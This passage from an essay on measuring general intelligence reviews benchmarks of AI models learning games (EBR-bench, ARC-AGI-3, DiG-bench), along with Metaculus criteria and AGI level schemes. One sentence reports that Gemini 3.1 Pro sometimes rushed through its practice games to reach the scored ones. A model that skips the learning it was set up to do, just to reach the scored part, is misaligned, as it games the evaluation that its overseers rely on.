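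Good play in familiar positions can hide these weaknesses. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that a model proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, despite using about five times as much reasoning as in familiar ones. The paper argues that a player who knows the rules may need longer in an unfamiliar position but shouldn't break the rules more often. It cites an experiment in which unfamiliar chess notation slowed people down without making them less accurate. That experiment changed how the pieces looked, not how they were arranged, so the comparison is indirect. Still, an examiner would be wise to include positions that rarely occur in ordinary games.

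### Legal moves and good moves

A player can score perfectly on rule-following and still play very badly, like the random player that made only legal moves in Catan and never won. The hardest LudoBench questions involve some planning, but Peper and colleagues excluded chance and hidden information so that each question would have a single answer. Where opponents mattered, the question specified how they would behave. The lumber question tests whether a model can work out how much lumber blue can collect, but not whether it can judge if blue should want lumber. In a real game, that depends on which roads and settlements the player hopes to build, what the next rolls may bring, and what the others would accept in a trade.

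These tests also show little about how well models learn from experience. A person who misreads a rule often finds out in the first game, when someone objects, and plays correctly from then on. Becker and colleagues gave the models no feedback on their mistakes, but suggest trying feedback in future work. A model that misread three rules but corrected each after one objection could be more useful in a game than one that kept misreading a single rule. To test for this, an examiner could correct a wrong answer and then ask about a different position where the same rule applies.

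## Tests of whether models can play unfamiliar games

To finish a game, a player has to apply the rules hundreds of times, follow a plan and cope with the results of early mistakes. Of the tests that give models a rulebook, one run by the research organisation Epoch AI comes closest to requiring all this. Since July 2026, Epoch AI has had models play Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative board game about exploring a wilderness, many times in a row. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. The game also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision, which spoiled many answers in LudoBench, matters much less.

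### Earthborne Rangers

In the benchmark, a model plays alone. It builds a deck of 24 cards and then travels, deals with creatures and obstacles, and pursues missions. The deck also represents the player's health and remaining time. Creatures and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) shows how much this matters. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds out of a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards per round and gets 5.3 rounds. These figures fit a simple formula, in which one further card leaves the deck each round and a player who loses $f$ cards to fatigue has

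$$\frac{24}{f+1}$$

rounds in a day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards, which gave them 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert. They often pursued an objective while a creature they could have dealt with cheaply went on tiring them.

Each playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives, which include completing missions, unlocking rewards and triggering notable events. The model has to discover these objectives itself.

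The prompt contains a compressed rulebook, the scoring method and instructions for using the tools. The model can also open the full rulebook and a glossary, look up cards, view the map, and ask a program for a route between two places. The model plays ten times, and the first eight playthroughs are for learning. Its score is the better of the last two, which raises everyone's score a little. For example, if a player is equally likely to achieve six or ten objectives, a single attempt averages eight, but the better of two averages nine.

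Ten playthroughs produce far more text than a model can process at once. When the text reaches a limit, usually 250,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), the software replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Epoch AI encourages the model to keep notes in files, because notes are its only reliable way to preserve details.

### Playing at once, improving and remembering

A model that scores well in its tenth playthrough may have understood the rulebook immediately, or it may have started badly and improved. A test of learning from a manual is mainly about how well the model plays at first. Retention is a separate ability, since someone who plays well after a weekend of practice may have forgotten most of it a month later.

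At launch, Epoch AI found that models played respectably from the start but barely improved. It guessed that new human players would achieve zero to eight objectives in their first playthrough, mostly towards the lower end, and that many would do worse than the models. But over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat. All three scored far below an experienced player, who had achieved 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

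The models made poor use of their practice games. Epoch AI estimates that the best deck can achieve up to twice as many objectives as the worst, so a sensible player would try many decks while the results didn't count. Counting only the main choices, there are 32 types of deck. Every model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes ended its practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

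Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, to test whether they could use good notes even if they couldn't write them. With the guide, the models achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, helped more. These gains are evidence that poor notes were part of the problem. But a model that reaches a high score by following step-by-step instructions may have learned very little about the game.

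From late July, Epoch AI measured the value of practice more directly. It ran each model with only two playthroughs, both of which counted, and compared the result with the score after eight practice games. If a model achieved 7 objectives without the practice games and 10 after them, its learning score would be 3. This is a much better measure than checking whether scores rise from one game to the next, because both scores are the better of two attempts and the model is playing for a high score in both. At first the learning scores were about zero or negative. By October, the finding that models don't improve with practice no longer held. Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

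These tests do not measure retention beyond a single run. The notes help the model remember earlier games in the same run, but each new run starts without them. An examiner could test retention by giving the finished notes to a fresh copy of the model, perhaps after it has learned a second game, and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

A project called AgenticSTS tried something similar with Slay the Spire 2, a digital card game. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, its software gave the model a short prompt for each decision, assembled from the rules, summaries of earlier games and a library of tactical advice, instead of a growing record of the game. The agent won 3 of 10 games without the stored material and 6 of 10 with the library. That difference has a margin of error of about 42 percentage points, so it could easily be luck. The library helped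 equally whether people had written the advice or software had generated it from templates, so the six wins don't show that the model worked out the lessons itself.

Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, reviewed EBR-bench for Epoch AI and thought the set-up held the models back. It found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of strategy, and suggested making the models reorganise them regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. That's reasonable if the aim is to see what a model does without help, but it means a low learning score can come from bad note-keeping as well as from failing to understand what went wrong.

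### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

In July and August 2026, 15 people were paid $30 an hour to play under conditions close to the models', with the same game engine and a text interface. Two dropped out. Epoch AI offered a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a level it labelled "better than AI", and a larger bonus for reaching 15. One person has since achieved all 21.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better in September. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to a summary on the Epoch AI staff page of *Benjamin Ou*, one of the benchmark's developers. It relied on one very powerful card that let it avoid most of the difficulties of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Other models had played it too, but none had used it to full effect.

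Epoch AI has banned the card because it wants to know whether models can learn the whole game rather than find "one weird trick". Its leaderboard now shows Astra's score without the card. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has found that the best models beat the median person on average and occasionally match the top person.

The ban makes sense for a benchmark meant to measure fatigue management, but it would be unfair in a contest with people. We would admire a human newcomer for finding a neglected card, so a manual-only examiner should forbid such discoveries only if the rules for people forbid them too. Epoch AI found that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models. It therefore mainly affects Astra, whose perfect scores show that it could find and use the card, but not that it was good at the rest of the game.

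The human comparison is less exact than "above the median person" suggests, because the median is the seventh-highest score among only 13 people. Epoch AI recruited them from its developers' acquaintances, and some had played Earthborne Rangers before. They had up to 60 hours, while a casual player in Carlini's sense has had several. A model that beats this group's median after ten playthroughs has probably passed the casual player's level, at least in this game. Testing whether it does so in its first game would require comparing the models' short runs with newcomers' first two playthroughs.

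### Invented counterparts of familiar games

An invented game protects against contamination better than one that is merely obscure. One set of tournaments pairs chess, Go and Connect 4 with invented counterparts. Their designer played them with friends and relatives, for a total of 90 games. Each tournament had six players: the humans (counted as one player), a program that moved at random, and four OpenAI models of successive generations, up to GPT-5. Each player faced every other player once, earning one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

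| Game | GPT-5 (out of 5) | Humans (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 | 5 |
| Fantastical chess | 4 | 4.5 |
| Go, on a small board | 4 | 5 |
| Shove | 5 | 4 |
| Connect 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Hugs and Kisses | 5 | 1 |

GPT-5 scored 13 out of 15 at the familiar games and 14 at the invented ones, where the designer had expected the models to do worse. The humans' score fell from 14 to 9.5. Recall of published strategy therefore can't have been GPT-5's main advantage. But the familiar games were a poor test of recall, because GPT-5 played chess badly, even missing wins that were one move away, though it had presumably been trained on a great deal of writing about chess.

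Most of the humans' decline came from one tournament, Hugs and Kisses. The humans scored higher than GPT-5 at the two games the designer considered most complex, chess and Fantastical chess, and GPT-5 scored higher at the two simplest, Connect 4 and Hugs and Kisses. Each scored higher at one of the two in between, Go and Shove. However, GPT-5 and the humans played each other only once in each game, which is too little to establish a pattern.

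These tournaments tested almost only immediate play, since no player had seen the invented games before or faced the same opponent twice. The designer thought this was unfair to the humans, who could have improved over 100 games while the models couldn't. EBR-bench's October results make the assumption that models can't improve doubtful for newer models with notebooks. Some people did learn within a single game. One kept pushing her own pieces off the board in Shove, then worked out a strategy and won. The invented games are now online, so repeating the experiment would require new ones.

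### Games without instructions

Other tests have no rulebook. In ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, a player sees a small abstract world, acts in it turn by turn, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. This is harder than learning from a manual in one respect, because nothing is explained. But it doesn't test whether the player can turn written instructions into sensible moves, which is the purpose of the manual test.

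The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Under the rule at launch, ARC Prize divided the second-best human's number of actions on a level by the model's and squared the result. If that person took 10 actions and a model took 20, the model got

$$\left(\frac{10}{20}\right)^2=25\%$$

for the level, even though it had solved it. As ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the foundation later replaced the second-best player with the median one, so that one lucky person no longer set the standard. The median covers only people who completed the level, so it is still a somewhat higher standard than the typical person who tried.

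Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models at launch, 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory-management features.

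With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

It is unclear how much of this progress will carry over to other games. ARC Prize keeps the test games private, so a model can't have memorised them, but developers can train models on similar ones. Epoch AI thought it plausible that such training had improved the models' results at Earthborne Rangers too. ARC-AGI-3's games also involve no chance and no opponents with plans of their own. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

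DiG-bench, short for Discovery in Games, has 70 text games with hidden rules and goals, in seven tiers of difficulty. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 469* that Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 did best, but succeeded only about 20% of the time in the hardest tier. Gemini 3.1 Pro got no further than the fourth tier. Clark gives no result for GPT-6 Astra.

He contrasts the 20% with individual humans' 100%, but this misreads the human result. At least one person beat each game, which doesn't mean anyone beat them all. If five people had each beaten a different fifth of the games, every game would have had a human winner, and each person would have scored 20%, the same as the best models. A fair comparison needs the average person's success rate. Without that figure, it's also unclear what would count as human parity, which Clark predicts models will reach by the middle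 of 2027.

### Which system took the test?

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same neural network run with different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

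| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In these games, Astra did better with memory and no extended reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. In the Standard harness, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into notes it can keep, though ARC Prize doesn't test this.

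An earlier OpenAI model had shown a similar gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. The software in the official test had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet responded that testers may not use harnesses built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report them along with the cost.

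Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that Astra's best score relied on a layer of software that rival developers can't use, and on heavy prompt optimisation. The complaint about rivals matters for ranking companies, which is the purpose of the Standard harness, but it matters much less for judging whether one system can learn a new game. Human players are allowed to remember their reasoning between moves, rather than having to continue from a few lines of notes. As for prompt optimisation, the features ARC Prize describes preserve and condense the model's own work, and contain no advice about the games.

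A test evaluates the model together with its memory and tools, so an examiner should specify all of them beforehand. In a manual test, general-purpose memory seems fair, but a list of good opening moves doesn't. Even apparently neutral settings can affect scores. When Epoch AI varied the point at which compaction begins, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better at the lower limit and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse. These differences, equal to almost three objectives and two and a half objectives respectively, are about as large as most leading models' gains from practice.

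Tools can change the task further. In another harness that let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver for one ARC-AGI-3 game, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools. Writing these programs is close to exploiting the loophole in the manual test that would let a system program its own simulator and practise in private.

### Can AI beat a new video game?

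NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues. They argue that most famous AI victories in games came from programs tuned to one game, which could fail if even the colours changed. Programs that plan ahead need a fast, accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and their successes at familiar ones depend on elaborate software built for each game. They propose that a truly general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation.

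Newer results contradict part of this. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, which is about the amount of practice the paper describes, and the best models now do better than the median participant. Astra's memory features weren't built for ARC-AGI-3, and even without them it scored over 60% on games it had never seen. Language models no longer generally do badly at unfamiliar games, if the games wait for the player and the software can describe them in text or on a simple grid.

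The claim is stronger for video games in the ordinary sense, with moving pictures and little time to react. Astra's best-known results in these come from famous games. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that it finished Portal in 24 hours and got further in Minecraft than any other AI system in a 141-hour test, though it lost its most valuable Minecraft items when the chest holding them was caught in an explosion, and then spent hours growing potatoes. Both games have been popular for more than a decade, and many guides explain how to play them, so neither result is evidence against a claim about new games.

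Slay the Spire is an intermediate case. Chen (2026) reports in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that leading models could barely win a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The original has been out for years, and the sequel is new but shares a good deal with it. Players of these video games can take as long as they like over each card, so results on them are better evidence about learning a board game than about learning a shooting game.

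Anyone who repeats the claim should also name the model, because the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 0.5% to over 60% in six months, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies meets the full manual-only protocol against human players.

| Study | Written rules | Was the game new? | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
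| Epoch AI | Yes | Obscure, but published | 13 people, each playing alone |
| Paired tournaments | Yes | Three of the six games | A few friends and relatives, as opponents |
| ARC Prize | No | Yes, in the private set | About 500 people, each playing alone |
| DiG-bench | No | Yes, mostly private | At least one person beat each game |

EBR-bench comes closest to the board-game test, because it combines a real rulebook, complete games, limited practice and people who played under similar conditions. But it has no opponents, so a model never has to bargain with anyone or guess what another player wants. Epoch AI also doesn't run the models without the rulebook for comparison. The paired tournaments had human opponents and new games, but far too few matches. None of their games involved dice, hidden cards or trading.

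Testing models properly on an altered version of Catan would be expensive but feasible. At Epoch AI's hourly rate, the 1,800 to 2,700 hours of people's time calculated earlier would cost $54,000 to $81,000, excluding the cost of the model. By comparison, the twelve ARC-AGI-3 runs in the table of Astra's scores cost about $360,000.

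## Other operational definitions and how tests combine

Many other proposals define AGI by what a system can do, and they differ mostly in which abilities they test. Together, the Imitation Game and the board game test require language, knowledge, reasoning and learning, but a system could pass both without handling physical objects.

### Coffee, college and employment

The best-known physical test is making coffee. In 2012 Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, and his colleagues suggested that a robot might count as generally intelligent if it could walk into an average American house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the machine and the coffee and work out what the buttons do. MIRI traces the idea to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who had predicted that nobody would ever build such a robot.

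The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included a harder version, cooking competently in any kitchen, in a list of five tasks. The others are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues think that failing some of these tasks may indicate that a system isn't an AGI, but passing them all might not be enough to show that it is.

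Goertzel's broader "robot college student" test requires a robot to enrol at a university, take classes as people do, and earn the degree. In 2013 MIRI ranked four tests from what seemed easiest to hardest: conversation, coffee, the degree and employment. Language models have since reached expert level in written examinations without a body, so the degree test may now be easier than the coffee test, at least at a university that teaches online.

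Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the employment test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. MIRI preferred this test to the other three and suggested listing economically important jobs and setting an exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson arguing for "educable systems" that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each job. Like the manual test, his goal depends on learning.

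Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. The pass mark is clear, but a specialised trading program might reach it, and most people would not.

### Secret games and secret jobs

Developers can prepare a system for any task they know about in advance. One remedy is to keep the task secret, as the Gardner test does with board games.

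Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, propose testing a system on a varied set of unannounced video games. The system receives the same images and sounds as a human player and acts through simulated versions of the same controls. To pass, it needs a better average ranking across the games than half of the human players. Adams and colleagues describe a similar test that also measures how long the system takes to learn each game. ARC-AGI-3 implements much of this with simpler graphics.

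Lehman and Miikkulainen argued that choosing games at random from a huge library would defeat hand-coded solutions. Random selection wouldn't prevent contamination, though, because guides to nearly every popular game are online.

Averaging the rankings can also hide failures. Suppose the system and nine people play ten games, and the system comes first in six and last in four. Its average rank is 4.6 and the people's is 5.6, so it would probably pass despite being the worst player in four games.

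Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, published in The Batch (2026), applies the same idea to office work. A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional. The subject has a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. It might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, and it doesn't have to convince anyone that it is human.

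Ng argues in *how to test for artificial general intelligence* that developers tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly, so a judge who is free to design any task gets a better measure of generality. The system must also learn something during the test, which makes Ng's test closer to the manual test than to the Imitation Game. But Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system must learn. If the judge sets only call-centre work, a pass would be little evidence that the system could learn bookkeeping. Ng would welcome a result in which every system failed, because he thinks this would deflate the hype around AGI and make an investment bubble less likely.

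### The Metaculus definitions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has two questions that define AGI by a list of criteria. A single system has to meet all of them. For Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), there are four:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" is.
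- It reaches the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges do their best to expose it and participants can exchange text, images and audio. It must control a robot that assembles a large model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people. It must also average 90% on exam questions in dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

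Another Metaculus question specifies a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in more detail. It lasts at least two hours, and both the judges and the human witnesses are experts on AI who try to make the machine fail. These conditions are strict, but the pass mark is fairly lenient. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, it passes if half the judges rank it above just one of them, even if the other half rank it last. Judges who ranked all six at random would put it last only one time in six.

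Both lists were still open questions in July 2026, but systems may well have met some of the criteria separately. Language models are especially good at exam questions and short programming problems. Models that achieve gold-medal results in olympiads should also manage school mathematics, but any model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. The conversation criteria are harder to judge. GPT-5 passed a fifteen-minute test with ordinary interrogators, which is much less demanding than two hours with determined ones. The Loebner Prize no longer exists, so someone would have to decide what would have won its silver award. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 makes the Atari criterion look more attainable, although Montezuma's Revenge also requires well-timed jumps. These results provide no evidence about whether a robot can build the Ferrari.

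On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions gave median dates of 23 August 2028 for the weaker definition and October 2032 for the stronger one. In March, a copy of the stronger question on Longterm Wiki had shown September 2032. Earlier copies of the two questions, from when fewer people had made forecasts, gave October 2026 and April 2030. The median has therefore moved later by about two years for the weaker definition and two and a half years for the stronger one, even though models have improved greatly. One possible reason is that forecasters have been paying closer attention to the detailed criteria, which require someone to test a system and announce the result. Companies have little reason to spend money on tests involving an old Atari game or a model car.

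Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stronger definition and has an expected date in 2036, based on only 23 traders. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a system unable to develop new abilities for itself might still meet the criteria. This objection is fair because, although the Ferrari kit does test whether a system can follow unfamiliar instructions, it is always the same kit, and developers have known about it for years.

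### Would most people pass?

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition of *human-level* AGI is too strict if most people would not meet it. The table shows whether most people would meet each definition.

| Definition | Task | Pass mark | Abilities sampled | Would most people pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed pair | Pass as a woman in writing; learn a board game from its manual | As often as men do; as well as casual players | Language, knowledge, reasoning, learning | About half, if each test is taken alone |
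| Coffee test | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | A cup of coffee | Physical action, knowledge, reasoning | Yes |
| Robot student | Study at a university | The degree | Language, knowledge, reasoning, learning, some physical action | Uncertain |
| Employment test | Do economically important jobs | Able to do the jobs on the list | All five | No |
| General video games | Play unannounced games | Better average rank than half the players | Reasoning and learning; language and knowledge in some games | About half |
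| Metaculus, weaker | Conversation, ambiguous sentences, mathematics, an Atari game | All four criteria | Language, knowledge, reasoning, learning | No |
| Metaculus, stronger | Conversation, model car, exam questions, programming | All four criteria | Language, knowledge, reasoning, physical action | No |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Convince expert judges for two hours | Half the judges rate it above a fifth of the people | Language, knowledge, reasoning | Yes |
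| Turing-AGI Test | Learn and do remote work | As well as a skilled human | Language, knowledge, reasoning, learning | Depends on the job |

Some of these results follow from the pass marks. Three-quarters of students fall below the 75th percentile in mathematics, so most people fail the weaker Metaculus definition on that criterion alone. The stronger definition requires that some humans can meet each criterion, but they need not be the same people. Hardly anyone knows enough law and medicine for the exam questions and is also an excellent programmer.

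MIRI concedes that the employment test is a little unfair, because probably no single human could pass exams for a long list of jobs. But it argues that some unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train much faster. This defence is reasonable if the examiner tests whether the system can learn each job, but a test that requires the system to already know all the jobs demands much more than human-level ability.

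The proposed pair of tests does comparatively well. A typical man has about an even chance of matching the men's average in the Imitation Game, as does a typical newcomer of matching other newcomers at the board game. Setting the pass marks slightly below average would let most people pass. A fixed pass mark of 50% in the Standard Turing Test can be harsher, since judges correctly identified the human in only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

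### Levels instead of a pass mark

A system that narrowly fails a test gets the same result as one that fails completely. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid this by rating systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at that level.

The performance scale starts at Level 0 (no AI). An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so Deep Blue was a Virtuoso at chess but not an AGI of any level. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI because it was competent at short essays and simple programming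 but not at most other tasks. They thought nobody had yet built a Competent AGI. The best current models would probably get higher ratings.

On this scale, matching casual players at an altered version of Catan would be roughly Competent performance at one task. It would still be useful evidence of generality, because Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new tasks essential and physical ability optional. They consider the Turing test insufficient because language models already passed some versions of it in 2023.

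They don't say which tasks a system has to do, or how many. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they expect that a system will have to pass a very high share of them, but probably not 100%, since people fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent. Their levels are therefore a way to describe results rather than a finished test. Their percentiles also set a high standard for generality. A person who speaks no French lacks the skill rather than being a below-average French speaker, and everyone lacks many skills, so hardly any individual would be Competent at most of the tasks that skilled adults do.

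### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests are related. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI. Physical skills don't count, and neither does economic value, since the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

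Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) 27 points and GPT-5 (2025) 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning about new problems and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, vision and retrieving learned information, 3 for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories. A test of long-term storage might be to recall the name of someone the system met the day before. Their website uses the same two models as its examples, so these scores are a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra or other models of 2026.

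The zero for long-term storage points to an ability that the two proposed tests don't measure. Someone who plays the Imitation Game for an hour and then learns a board game in an evening never has to remember anything the next day. A system with no long-term storage could pass both tests, unless the examiner spread the board games over several days and stopped it from keeping notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call aids that make up for a missing ability "capability contortions". Their example is putting an enormous amount of text into a model's working memory because it can't store what it has learned. But people write notes too, and nobody thinks they are less intelligent for it. The objection to such aids is strongest for work that lasts weeks, because the notes become too long to use.

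A total of 100 points is also a very high standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not simply someone with a degree. An adult who has forgotten calculus would score below 100. A blind person would lose most of the 10 points for vision and the 4 for visual working memory, but would still have general intelligence.

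### What an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can be misleading. A system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

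With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, which is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, is 30, and at $p=-1$ the result is 18. If $p$ keeps falling, the result approaches 10, the lower score.

Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ between −1 and 1, which reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (the figure Fourati used) to 24%. The scores fall because the models' abilities were uneven, but how far they fall depends on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With GPT-5's published profile, replacing zeros with one-millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and replacing them with 1% gives about 39%, although nobody can measure an ability finely enough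 to tell those two replacements apart.

Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because many ways of combining ten scores would give a similar number.

### What requiring both tests achieves

The proposed pair combines results as strictly as possible, since no performance on one test can make up for failing the other. This strictness helps less if contamination lets a system that lacks generality pass both.

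Suppose such a system passes the Imitation Game with probability 0.5 and the board game with probability 0.2. If the passes are independent, it passes both with probability $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. If they aren't, the probability can be as high as 0.2, because a system can't pass both tests more often than it passes the harder one. It reaches 0.2 when every non-general system that passes the board game also passes the Imitation Game, so that adding the Imitation Game excludes none of the systems that wrongly passed the board game. The probability could also be below 0.1, if the tricks that work in one test make the other harder to pass.

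Requiring both tests also excludes general systems that write oddly or refuse to lie. Suppose general systems pass the board game with probability 0.9 and the Imitation Game with probability 0.6. If these passes are independent, only 54% of general systems pass both, so an examiner who requires both tests would miss 46% of them, compared with 10% for the board game alone.

Whether adding the Imitation Game is worth it depends on the ratio of a general system's chance of passing to a non-general system's. With these invented numbers, the ratio for the board game alone is $0.9/0.2=4.5$. Requiring both tests raises it to $0.54/0.1=5.4$ if the non-general systems' passes are independent, which makes a pass slightly better evidence. If every non-general system that passes the board game also passes the Imitation Game, the ratio falls to $0.54/0.2=2.7$ and a pass is considerably worse evidence.

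Longer lists of criteria have the same drawback. A general system with a 90% chance of meeting each of four independent criteria would meet all of them only 66% of the time. Accepting a pass in *either* test would be too lenient, because 60% of the non-general systems in the example would pass at least one if their passes were independent. Reporting the two results separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for their ten abilities, would be more informative. A single "fail" would not show whether an AI could learn new games well but not pass for a person, or the reverse.

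### Is human-level generality a good target?

All these definitions treat human abilities as the standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that this is a mistake because human intelligence isn't general at all. Evolution made us good at what our survival required, such as walking and planning, and we don't notice how much lies outside this range. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, but ordinary chess programs beat him easily. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

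Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem that no single learning method works best for every problem.

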